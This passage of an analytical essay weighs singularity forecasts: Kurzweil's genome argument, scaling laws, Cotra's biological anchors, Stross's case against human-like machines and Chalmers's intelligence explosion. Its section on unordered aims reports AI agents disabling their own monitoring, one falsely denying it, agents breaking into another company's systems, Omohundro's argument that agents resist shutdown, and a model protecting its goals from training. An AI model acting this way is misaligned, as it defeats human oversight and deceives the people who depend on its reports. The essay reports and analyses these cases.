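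In *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil answers that the overall growth of technology is highly predictable even though individual inventions are not, just as the behaviour of a whole gas is predictable although the path of one molecule is not. The analogy holds for price-performance, which anyone can measure in operations per dollar, but less well for knowledge of the brain, which has no such unit. The lack of a unit also weakens the opposing argument. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen and Greaves described progress as slow without measuring it, so a reader cannot tell whether it is too slow to succeed by 2045.

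The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, objected that researchers treated early successes as evidence that the last step would follow. Climbing a hill takes someone steadily higher, but that doesn't mean more climbing will take them to the sky. Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

Dreyfus aimed this criticism mainly at programs that reasoned with explicit rules. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, contrasted that approach with neural networks, which relied on statistics instead of logic. The brothers thought everyday common sense was a skill that nobody could write down as rules. They were more open to neural networks, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs.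 They were largely right about rules, and AI researchers eventually stopped trying to write common sense by hand.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (*The Emperor's New Mind*, 1989) went further and argued that no program could match a mind. They relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true sentence the rules cannot prove. The sentence in effect states that the rules cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and so cannot be following those rules. But the sentence is sure to be true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for rules complicated enough to describe a brain. A machine can also prove that if the rules are consistent, the sentence is true, and this is usually all that a mathematician knows.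 Most logicians reject the argument for these reasons. Even if it were sound, it would not identify any practical task at which machines must fail.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil had another reply to claims that the brain is too complicated to reproduce. He argued that its design must be fairly simple because the genome has to contain it. The biologist P. Z. Myers quotes the calculation from a 2010 press report:

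- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits or about 800 million bytes.
- Much of this is repetition, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Kurzweil had already used a similar figure, 23 million bytes, in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge. He estimated that a list of the brain's connections would hold a million times more information than the genome. He attributed the gap to the genome specifying processes that start at random and then organise themselves. He later added that the brain repeats its parts, with one small module occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

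Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is like the data for building a brain, while the program is the whole process of development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he estimated Kurzweil's method would compress to about 12 bytes. RHEB's function depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment because they could not read it from the sequence.

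Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed deriving a brain from the genome, and was only using the genome's size to estimate the maximum complexity of the brain's design. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, argued that the genome's size sets no such limit, because later steps keep adding information. By Kurzweil's reasoning, he wrote, someone could count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that all the operating systems and games it runs must be simple.

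Information theory supports a weaker version of Kurzweil's claim. A complete description of something never has to be longer than a program that produces it plus a description of everything the program depends on. A few lines of code can produce a trillion digits of pi, so those digits contain little information. A genome depends on an egg cell, the laws of chemistry and whatever the growing body takes in from outside. Myers correctly objected that Kurzweil's figure leaves these out. Including them might still give a modest total for a newborn's brain, because the laws of chemistry can be stated briefly. The total for an adult's brain would not be modest, because experience adds information to a brain much as people add software to a chip. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds information, and noted that AI systems can learn too.

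Even a correct limit on the design's size would not show that the design is easy to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, and knowing the size of the genome doesn't help identify which of them would work. Large language models are a more recent, comparable case, since a few thousand lines of code can define and train a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Kurzweil was therefore right that the design of a powerful learning system can be compact, but researchers took decades to find this one.

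### Software that nobody wrote

Allen and Greaves assumed that people have to understand an ability before they can build it into a machine. Machine learning doesn't require this understanding. A language model starts as a neural network with random weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would have made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts each one slightly in the better direction. After trillions of tokens, the weights amount to a text-prediction program that nobody wrote or fully understands.

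Lanier dismissed the possibility of software that improves itself. He had in mind programs that evolve, and a decade of work on them had produced nothing that made software better in general. Evolution changes a program at random and keeps the changes that help, so each trial tests only one set of changes. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, instead finds a direction of improvement for all the weights together, using about three times the computation needed to run the network once. This makes it practical to search for improvements to a network with a hundred billion weights, which would otherwise be hopeless.

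In 2010 Myers, a biologist, wrote that simulating a brain from the genome would first require predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, and pointed out that nobody had solved that problem. By the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Its designers trained a network on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century, without working out a new theory of folding. But Myers correctly predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020.

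The computer scientist Richard Sutton described the general pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in what people know about the task. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing eventually did better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. His lesson only partly supports the argument from computing power, because someone still had to invent the methods that could use the extra computing.

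Researchers can also measure how much a given increase in computing helps. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *L* is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. A model with loss *L* is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among e^*L* equally likely tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOPs.

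For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of about 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens. Making both the model and its training text ten times larger takes 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.81, equivalent to 6.1 tokens. The part of the loss that training can remove falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Returns diminish steadily but predictably over a very wide range, which gave companies the confidence to spend billions of dollars on larger models.

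The same formula shows two limits on what computing power can do alone. Without more text, even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.85. The loss also depends on how computing is divided between model size and training text. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model took nearly as much computing to train as Chinchilla, but it had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. The formula gives Gopher a higher loss, 1.99, and Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points better on a broad test of knowledge. The formula also cannot predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, such as whether it could prove a theorem.

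### Training runs and human lifetimes

If the software comes from learning, a forecaster needs an estimate of training compute as well as of the brain's speed. The simplest one treats growing up as the brain's training. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith thought was probably enough, then over the first 32 years of life, which is about 10^9 seconds, it performs:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

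AI developers passed this figure several years ago. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, a tenth of a lifetime's computation, and Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 to train PaLM in 2022. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which puts the largest runs now at roughly 10^27 FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes.

PaLM was not a human-level machine, so this estimate was too low for the methods of 2022. The brain may perform more than 10^15 FLOP/s, but even at 10^17, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which the largest training runs have also passed. A newborn's brain already has a lot of structure from evolution, whereas a network starts with random weights. People also learn from far fewer words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million by age 32. Chinchilla's training text was about 3,000 times longer,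 although people also learn by seeing, touching and acting.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned this kind of comparison into a detailed forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

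training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the computing the model does in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra's central value was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. *H* is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might wait years. *KP*^*α* is the number of lessons of that length that a model with *P* parameters needs, and Cotra's central value for *P* was 3 × 10^14. If the model needs about one lesson per parameter and each lasts 30 subjective seconds, training takes about 10^32 FLOP.

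Cotra did not know which biological comparison was right, so she weighted six of them. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her figures, which all assume the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
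| Genome | Brain-like computing, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

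She then estimated when developers could afford these amounts of computing. She expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years, and spending to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The model gave a probability of about 8 per cent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that this forecast was close to her own view at the time.

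In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power. He argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to how much the other needs. The brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level machines for the year when computers can run on 20 watts. On this view, the timing depends on how much researchers know about building minds, which can't be measured from biology.

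Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions that Yudkowsky half-seriously gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

Five years later, Cotra's median date already looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander explained why, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently algorithms use it, was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. She had been nearly right about spending and prices. Her main mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it improved by about 200 per cent.

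Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 takes about 21 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but about 11 if it grows 10.7-fold. The faster rate moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put the new growth rates into a later version of the model.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not practise on one directly. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found most of the improvements. Cotra said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model.

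This also counts against Lanier's view that hardware improves exponentially while software stagnates, because AI software has recently improved faster than hardware. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year at Epoch AI's rate. At the rate in Crox's assessment, a year of software improvements has the same effect as tripling the computing used to train a model.

Better growth rates do not fix the anchors themselves. In a comment Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a weakness in Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however much algorithms had improved.

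*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, makes a broader criticism. Rough estimates can work well when each part is nearly right. If five numbers in a calculation are each wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But no such rule applies when nobody knows whether a number is relevant to the question. The reply argues that the computing nematodes did has no bearing on how people evolved, and that a method that allows such an estimate should make readers doubt its other estimates too.

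The reply also credits Yudkowsky with foreseeing that new methods would disrupt the calculation. From 2024, developers made models much better by letting them work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computing power each time the model runs. Cotra's forecasting model did not account for this. Alexander thought the change was too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. One reader objected that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

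Cotra's forecast shows that growth in computing and efficiency can predict roughly how fast AI improves, but it has not shown how much of either is enough. The largest runs of 2026, at 10^27 FLOP with algorithms about 700 times as efficient as those of 2020, are equivalent to roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP on Cotra's scale. That is well past her lifetime anchor but still more than a hundred times below the next one. Progress has also continued to be faster than Cotra expects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her 14 January forecasts about software engineering already felt much too cautious within weeks.

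### The record to December 2026

In November 2026, an AI model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

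Neuroscientists still have no theory of how a mathematician finds a proof, but the engineers who built Claude did not need one. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that software of this kind would require a deep understanding of human cognition. Their complexity brake may well slow brain science, but people built capable machines by another route. It is too early to judge their forecast that no singularity will come by 2045.

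Lanier's doubts about software have also fared badly. He thought it unlikely that a neural network would ever become powerful enough to rewrite its own operating system. He argued that the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much, just as germs soon adapt to new drugs but would take ages to evolve into owls. He also expected work on software to occupy almost every living person. Yet AI agents now complete days' worth of skilled programming.

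However, he was right that faster chips would not be enough without new ideas. Modern language models depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on later methods for training models to reason. A company with the computing power of 2026 but only the algorithms of 2000 could not have built Claude. The models also learned from text and code that people had written over many years. Human guidance still mattered in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

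Dreyfus's warning is harder to judge, because nobody knows how far away the goal is. AI has advanced much further than he expected, and networks without bodies or human needs have learned to handle a great deal of common sense. But success in mathematics and programming is weaker evidence about work that a program can't grade. In those two fields, a proof checker or a set of tests can verify a model's answers, so developers can use computing power to improve the model by having it make millions of attempts and reinforcing the successful ones.

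Judging research proposals is one example. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reported a November rerun with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below 50 per cent.

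A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so the test cannot rank the models reliably or show that they are getting worse. But the gap between 60 and 77 per cent suggests that AI still judges research proposals worse than people do. The labels are also experts' opinions, not a record of which projects succeeded.

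## Would anyone want to build a human-like mind?

Premise 4 of the argument from computing power rests on the unstated assumption that whoever can build a human-level machine will build one. The British novelist Charlie Stross challenged this in 2011, arguing that people want machines to do useful work and so have little reason to create a mind like ours, which would make a poor worker. He was largely right about what customers want. But a machine can match human abilities without resembling a human, and it can act on aims that no customer asked for.

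### Stross's essay

Stross qualified as a pharmacist and then studied computer science before he became known as a science fiction writer. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through a singularity, and many readers assumed that he expected one. He corrected them in a June 2011 blog essay, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the essay along with the first comments.

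The long version is more cautious. Stross wrote that he could not prove that no singularity would come, because he would have to prove that something nobody had really attempted was impossible. He offered only guesses about what was likely. A reader of Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* quoted another comment, in which Stross said he was not convinced that the singularity wouldn't happen, but was just tired of fans who demanded to know exactly how soon they could upload themselves.

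Only one of the three arguments is about whether people will build superhuman machines. Another concerns mind uploading, which Stross thought might be possible but would provoke fierce religious opposition. The last concerns Bostrom's simulation argument, that we may be living in a simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Stross thought nobody inside it could disprove this, and he doubted that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would choose ones as primitive as us.

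The essay contains no comparison between neurons and bits, and no estimate of the brain's computing power. Stross's argument about superhuman machines instead starts from what people would choose to build. It has four premises:

1. Superhuman AI would come by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence arose from human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped people to survive.
3. People who pay for a machine want work from it, so they will leave out our need for sleep, our laziness, our unstable moods and any motivations of its own.
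4. A conscious machine might deserve rights, so society may restrict the research that could produce one.

Stross concluded that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and that superhuman AI is therefore unlikely too. He did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, or a robot housekeeper that spent all its time watching television. He expected machines that sense and respond to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

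### Human-level without being human-like

"Human-equivalent" has two meanings in this argument. In premise 1 it means as capable as a person, since a machine must match people before it can surpass them. In the other premises it means like a person, with consciousness, moods and aims of its own. The conclusion follows only if a machine as capable as a person must also be like one. Stross gave no reason to believe this, and his forecast of increasingly helpful machines suggests he may not have believed it.

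A commenter on CodeProject described one way to fill the gap. Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if a machine would need full human-level intelligence to do it. Perhaps understanding language, taking hints or driving a car also requires consciousness and a will. The commenter found this increasingly implausible, because computers could already do about half of the tasks on lists of AI-complete tasks without being conscious.

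The argument would fail even if the gap were filled. If useful work requires consciousness and a will, everyone who wants a capable assistant has a reason to build a conscious one, so premise 3 is false. If it doesn't, engineers can build a human-level machine without them, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Both sides used flight as an analogy. Stross told an interviewer that speculating about runaway AI was like asking, in 1901, whether an aircraft with flapping wings might eventually lay eggs. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity idea, answered critics of human-level AI by pointing out that nobody had to copy a bird to achieve flight. The two analogies are compatible, because aeroplanes never came to reproduce like birds but did fly faster and higher than any bird within a few decades.

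The economist Robin Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that Stross hardly disagreed with the people he was criticising. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would probably accept that designers would make AI attentive to people's needs and free of human failings. But we can infer little from that about when such AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how it will affect economic growth. The objection is strong. AI agents without human needs such as sleep now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

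Premise 2 is a stronger argument against plans to copy the brain. Stross added in the comments that human intelligence might be so specialised as "the operating system for a shaved plains ape" that engineers could not easily modify it. Machine learning avoids that difficulty, but it still introduces human traits through the training text. A language model learns by predicting what people have written, which includes threats, excuses and pleas for mercy as well as proofs. It can therefore produce the words of a frightened or resentful person without having a body, an evolutionary history or any feelings. Leaving out what Stross called the "annoying bits" takes deliberate work because the training text is full of them.

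### Who would pay for it?

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam extended the point about customers to investment in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014 as a guest post on Stross's blog. Naam had no doubt that people could build digital minds, but he thought there was a "huge lack of incentive" to do so. He argued that Google Search was probably the most profitable AI in the world, and that making it sentient would have brought Google nothing. A company that wanted a sentient machine would have to fund research for an unknown time, possibly decades, with no obvious product at the end.

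Naam accepted that people would want an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions and deal with others on their behalf. He thought it would not need sentience, just as chess programs had turned out not to, and that customers would prefer one without it. This was a good prediction, since commercial assistants now do much of what he described and their makers sell them as tools.

But Naam also wrote that the lack of incentives meant very little work on "strong AI" was happening. This does not follow from a lack of demand for sentience, because demand for good servants is also demand for general ability. A secretary has to understand ordinary language, plan, notice mistakes and judge what other people want, and these abilities are useful in most office jobs. One critic of Stross argued similarly in 2011 that a household machine that could clean, shop, cook, drive and recognise that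 its owner was having a heart attack would already need broad powers of learning and reasoning.

By 2026, general-purpose AI models were clearly bringing in a lot of money. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic told investors its quarterly revenue had risen by nearly 50 per cent to $16.8 billion. That is an annual rate of about $67 billion for a company whose main product is a general-purpose model. Companies have also spent more on training each year, which they would not do if they saw no incentive.

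The heads of these companies also say openly that they are pursuing human-level AI. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a collection of excerpts, includes a summary of their statements. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Both men's companies profit from the excitement, so these remarks are poor evidence that the goal is close, but they are much better evidence that someone wants to reach it.

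The novelist Bruce Sterling objected in a commentary for Edge that a Singularity "has no business model". That may be true, but nobody has to finance a singularity as a single project. Developers only need each model to earn enough, or seem likely to earn enough, to fund the next one.

The argument that nobody would want to build a human-like mind is also weak because it requires nearly everybody to lack that desire. A commenter named Simon on CodeProject wrote that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. Wanting one was not enough in 2011 and still isn't, because training a leading model costs far more than an enthusiast can afford. Customers and investors can therefore block an expensive project they dislike, but they lose that power as costs fall.

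A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. At the rates that Epoch AI and Crox found, cheaper computing and better algorithms together make it about 4.5 times cheaper each year to train a model of a given ability. For a model that costs $1 billion today, five years at these rates would give:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 4.5^5 ≈ $540,000

The hardware shortage of 2026 shows that such rates can falter, and some of the savings depend on methods that companies keep secret. Even so, if the cost of building a human-like mind keeps falling, a lack of commercial demand can only delay its construction.

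Another commenter asked who would spend 5 to 15 years raising a computer, especially when better hardware would appear before it grew up. This would be a serious obstacle if machines had to learn at a child's pace. But developers train models in months and can then sell any number of copies, an advantage Moravec had already counted on.

Willison also quotes a later remark by Stross himself, from November 2023, that technologists rich enough to bend reality to their desires had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". If he was right, a founder's ambitions can decide what a company builds, even if its customers would be happy with less.

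### The ethical barrier

Premise 4 doesn't depend on demand for human-like minds. Stross asked whether shutting down a conscious program would be murder. He also asked whether it would be genocide to breed programs towards consciousness by artificial evolution, which discards most of its candidates. He thought society might restrict such research as tightly as it restricts destructive research on human embryos. Naam added that a sentient machine might ask for privacy, freedom or the vote. He doubted that any investor or university would want to deal with this, and expected the controversy to slow research greatly.

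The barrier has been weak so far because, while a regulator can tell whether a laboratory is using human embryos, there is no agreed test for whether a program is conscious. Developers have built machines that prove theorems and write software without first settling whether those machines are conscious. The barrier may still matter if scientists find such a test, or if the public comes to believe that certain machines can suffer. It would then restrict the machines that people regard as conscious, but not equally capable machines that they don't.

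Stross does not regard today's large language models (LLMs) as conscious. In an August 2026 post about his own writing, excerpted on oook.info, he saw "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He called them word-association mechanisms that have no bodies and cannot connect the text they process with anything in the real world. He attributed the impression that they have minds to evolution. Our ancestors survived by inferring a lion's presence from its droppings and the absence of gazelles, and we infer a mind from text in the same way. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this tendency in the 1960s, when people credited his simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding.

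That explains why fluent text is poor evidence of sentience. Stross's claim that models have no connection with the real world is weaker, because many models now process images and sound as well as text, and agents run programs and use the results to correct their mistakes. People in the industry disagree about how much this connection matters. According to an essay by Alberto Romero in the same collection, Hassabis doubts that language is enough for general intelligence and is betting on models that learn to simulate the world. Stross also doubts that language is enough, but Hassabis treats this as an engineering problem.

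Stross still wants what he described in 2011, a machine that serves its user as a hand does. Alexander Antipov (2026) reports in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл*, a Russian news article on the same post, that Stross would accept a program that analysed a manuscript, listed its scenes in order and tracked where each character appeared. It would have to run on his own computer and, like a spell-checker, supply information but leave the writing to him. He advises other professional authors to avoid large language models, partly because developers trained them on authors' books without consent. He is a party to the lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

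Antipov also reports Stross's complaint that AI companies make their services as attractive as possible now so that they can charge for access later. This points to a complication the 2011 essay left out, which is that an assistant's maker and its user may want different things from it.

### Aims that nobody ordered

Stross's essay includes a proposal for keeping machines obedient, which he credited to the novelist Karl Schroeder. It assumes that consciousness is a mechanism by which a body models its own internal states. Most people's models are about themselves, but some people with brain damage attach their sense of identity to an external object, or believe they are dead while still walking about. If the self that a mind models is not fixed, engineers might build a machine whose sense of self is centred on its user. It would experience the user's needs as its own and have no competing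 interests.

Stross thought a machine that took its user's needs as its own might harm the user by accident, but would be no more likely to attack the user deliberately than people are to shoot themselves. He also thought it would not try to raise its own intelligence. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Even if someone could, one that took a swindler's needs as its own would be a danger to everyone else.

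Stross used the idea in his novel *Rule 34*, published a few weeks after the essay. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, describes its central character as an out-of-control spam filter. It has no self-awareness in the usual sense, but it works out people's weaknesses and manipulates unstable individuals into killing spammers and con artists. Farrell thought manipulation this precise was unlikely in reality. A novel's plot is not evidence about real machines, but this one illustrates a danger missing from premise 3: a machine with no wishes of its own can still pursue its assigned task in ways its owners would never approve.

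The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had given a general reason to expect this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine reasons to stay switched on, to gather resources and to stop people from changing the goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running. The site may fail if someone switches the agent off, so an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle, even if it has no fear of death. Greater intelligence would also help with most tasks, so Stross's comparison with a hand, which does not make plans, is unconvincing.

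Designers cannot simply decide to leave such aims out, because they do not write a trained model's motives directly. They reward successful behaviour, and the model develops whatever tendencies produce it. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks despite obstacles, the agent may learn to treat a safety check as another obstacle. Such tendencies can arise even if no customer wants them, as software bugs do.

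Events in 2026 partly support this. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents completed, but the cases do show that machines sold as obedient assistants can still behave in ways their makers did not want.

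Some writers reject the idea that AI systems have motives. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, denies that an AI "went rogue", and attributes such language to a corporate culture in which AI developers frighten themselves with their own stories. The economist Brad DeLong, in another essay that oook.info excerpts, finds neither malice nor a mind in an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. He thinks the agents made millions of blind attempts at machine speed until one worked, and the eerie sentences in their reasoning only repeated what people had once written in similar situations.

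DeLong may be right that the system has no mind, but his account also explains how such a system can get past a barrier that people meant to keep closed. It makes little difference to the owner of the computers on the other side whether the agent wanted to get in or was only completing a task. In premise 3, Stross does not distinguish these two cases. He treats unwanted aims as a human failing, like laziness, that a machine won't have unless someone puts it there.

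*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This is close to the loyal machine that Stross hoped for, but if a model misunderstands what its developers want, the same reasoning could lead it to protect the mistake from the training meant to correct it. Apollo Research similarly warned that such reasoning could preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

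## Would human-level machines go on to become superhuman?

Premise 5 of the argument from computing power is that human-level machines will soon lead to superhuman ones. "Superhuman" can mean three things. Machines may beat people in some fields, as chess programs have done for decades. They may beat people in every field. Or they may improve one another in a runaway process, which Good called an intelligence explosion, so quickly that people can no longer follow or control what happens. Critics of premise 5 mainly dispute the third possibility. Few dispute the first, and some expect the second.

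### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

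He used "soon" to mean within decades. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

He based the second premise on the way engineers are likely to reach human-level AI. If they use machine learning, they can then improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

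The third premise depends on each machine designing a more intelligent one. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the ability to design machines rises in step with intelligence, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 steps, intelligence has grown more than 100-fold.

This chain assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Without it, the gains can shrink until progress nearly stops. If the first step adds 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

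Chalmers gave only thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Two years later, responding to 26 articles about his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis, because he thought his argument might depend largely on it.

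### What small differences in returns can do

A simple equation shows why the thesis matters so much:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*

*I* is the intelligence of the best machines, *c* sets the initial speed of improvement, and *k* measures the returns to intelligence, so that doubling *I* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*k*. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

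| *k* | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 612 years | The percentage growth rate keeps falling |
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 100 years | The percentage growth rate falls slowly |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 69 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 50 years | *I* becomes infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | 5.0 years | 10 years | *I* becomes infinite after 10 years |

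If each generation of machines takes the same time to build, the proportionality thesis corresponds to *k* = 1. It is hard to estimate *k* from the first doubling of intelligence, which takes about seven years whether *k* is 0.9 or 1.1. A thousandfold increase, however, takes half a century longer at 0.9 than at 1.1. A value above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast explosion, since at 1.1 the first tenfold increase still takes about 21 years.

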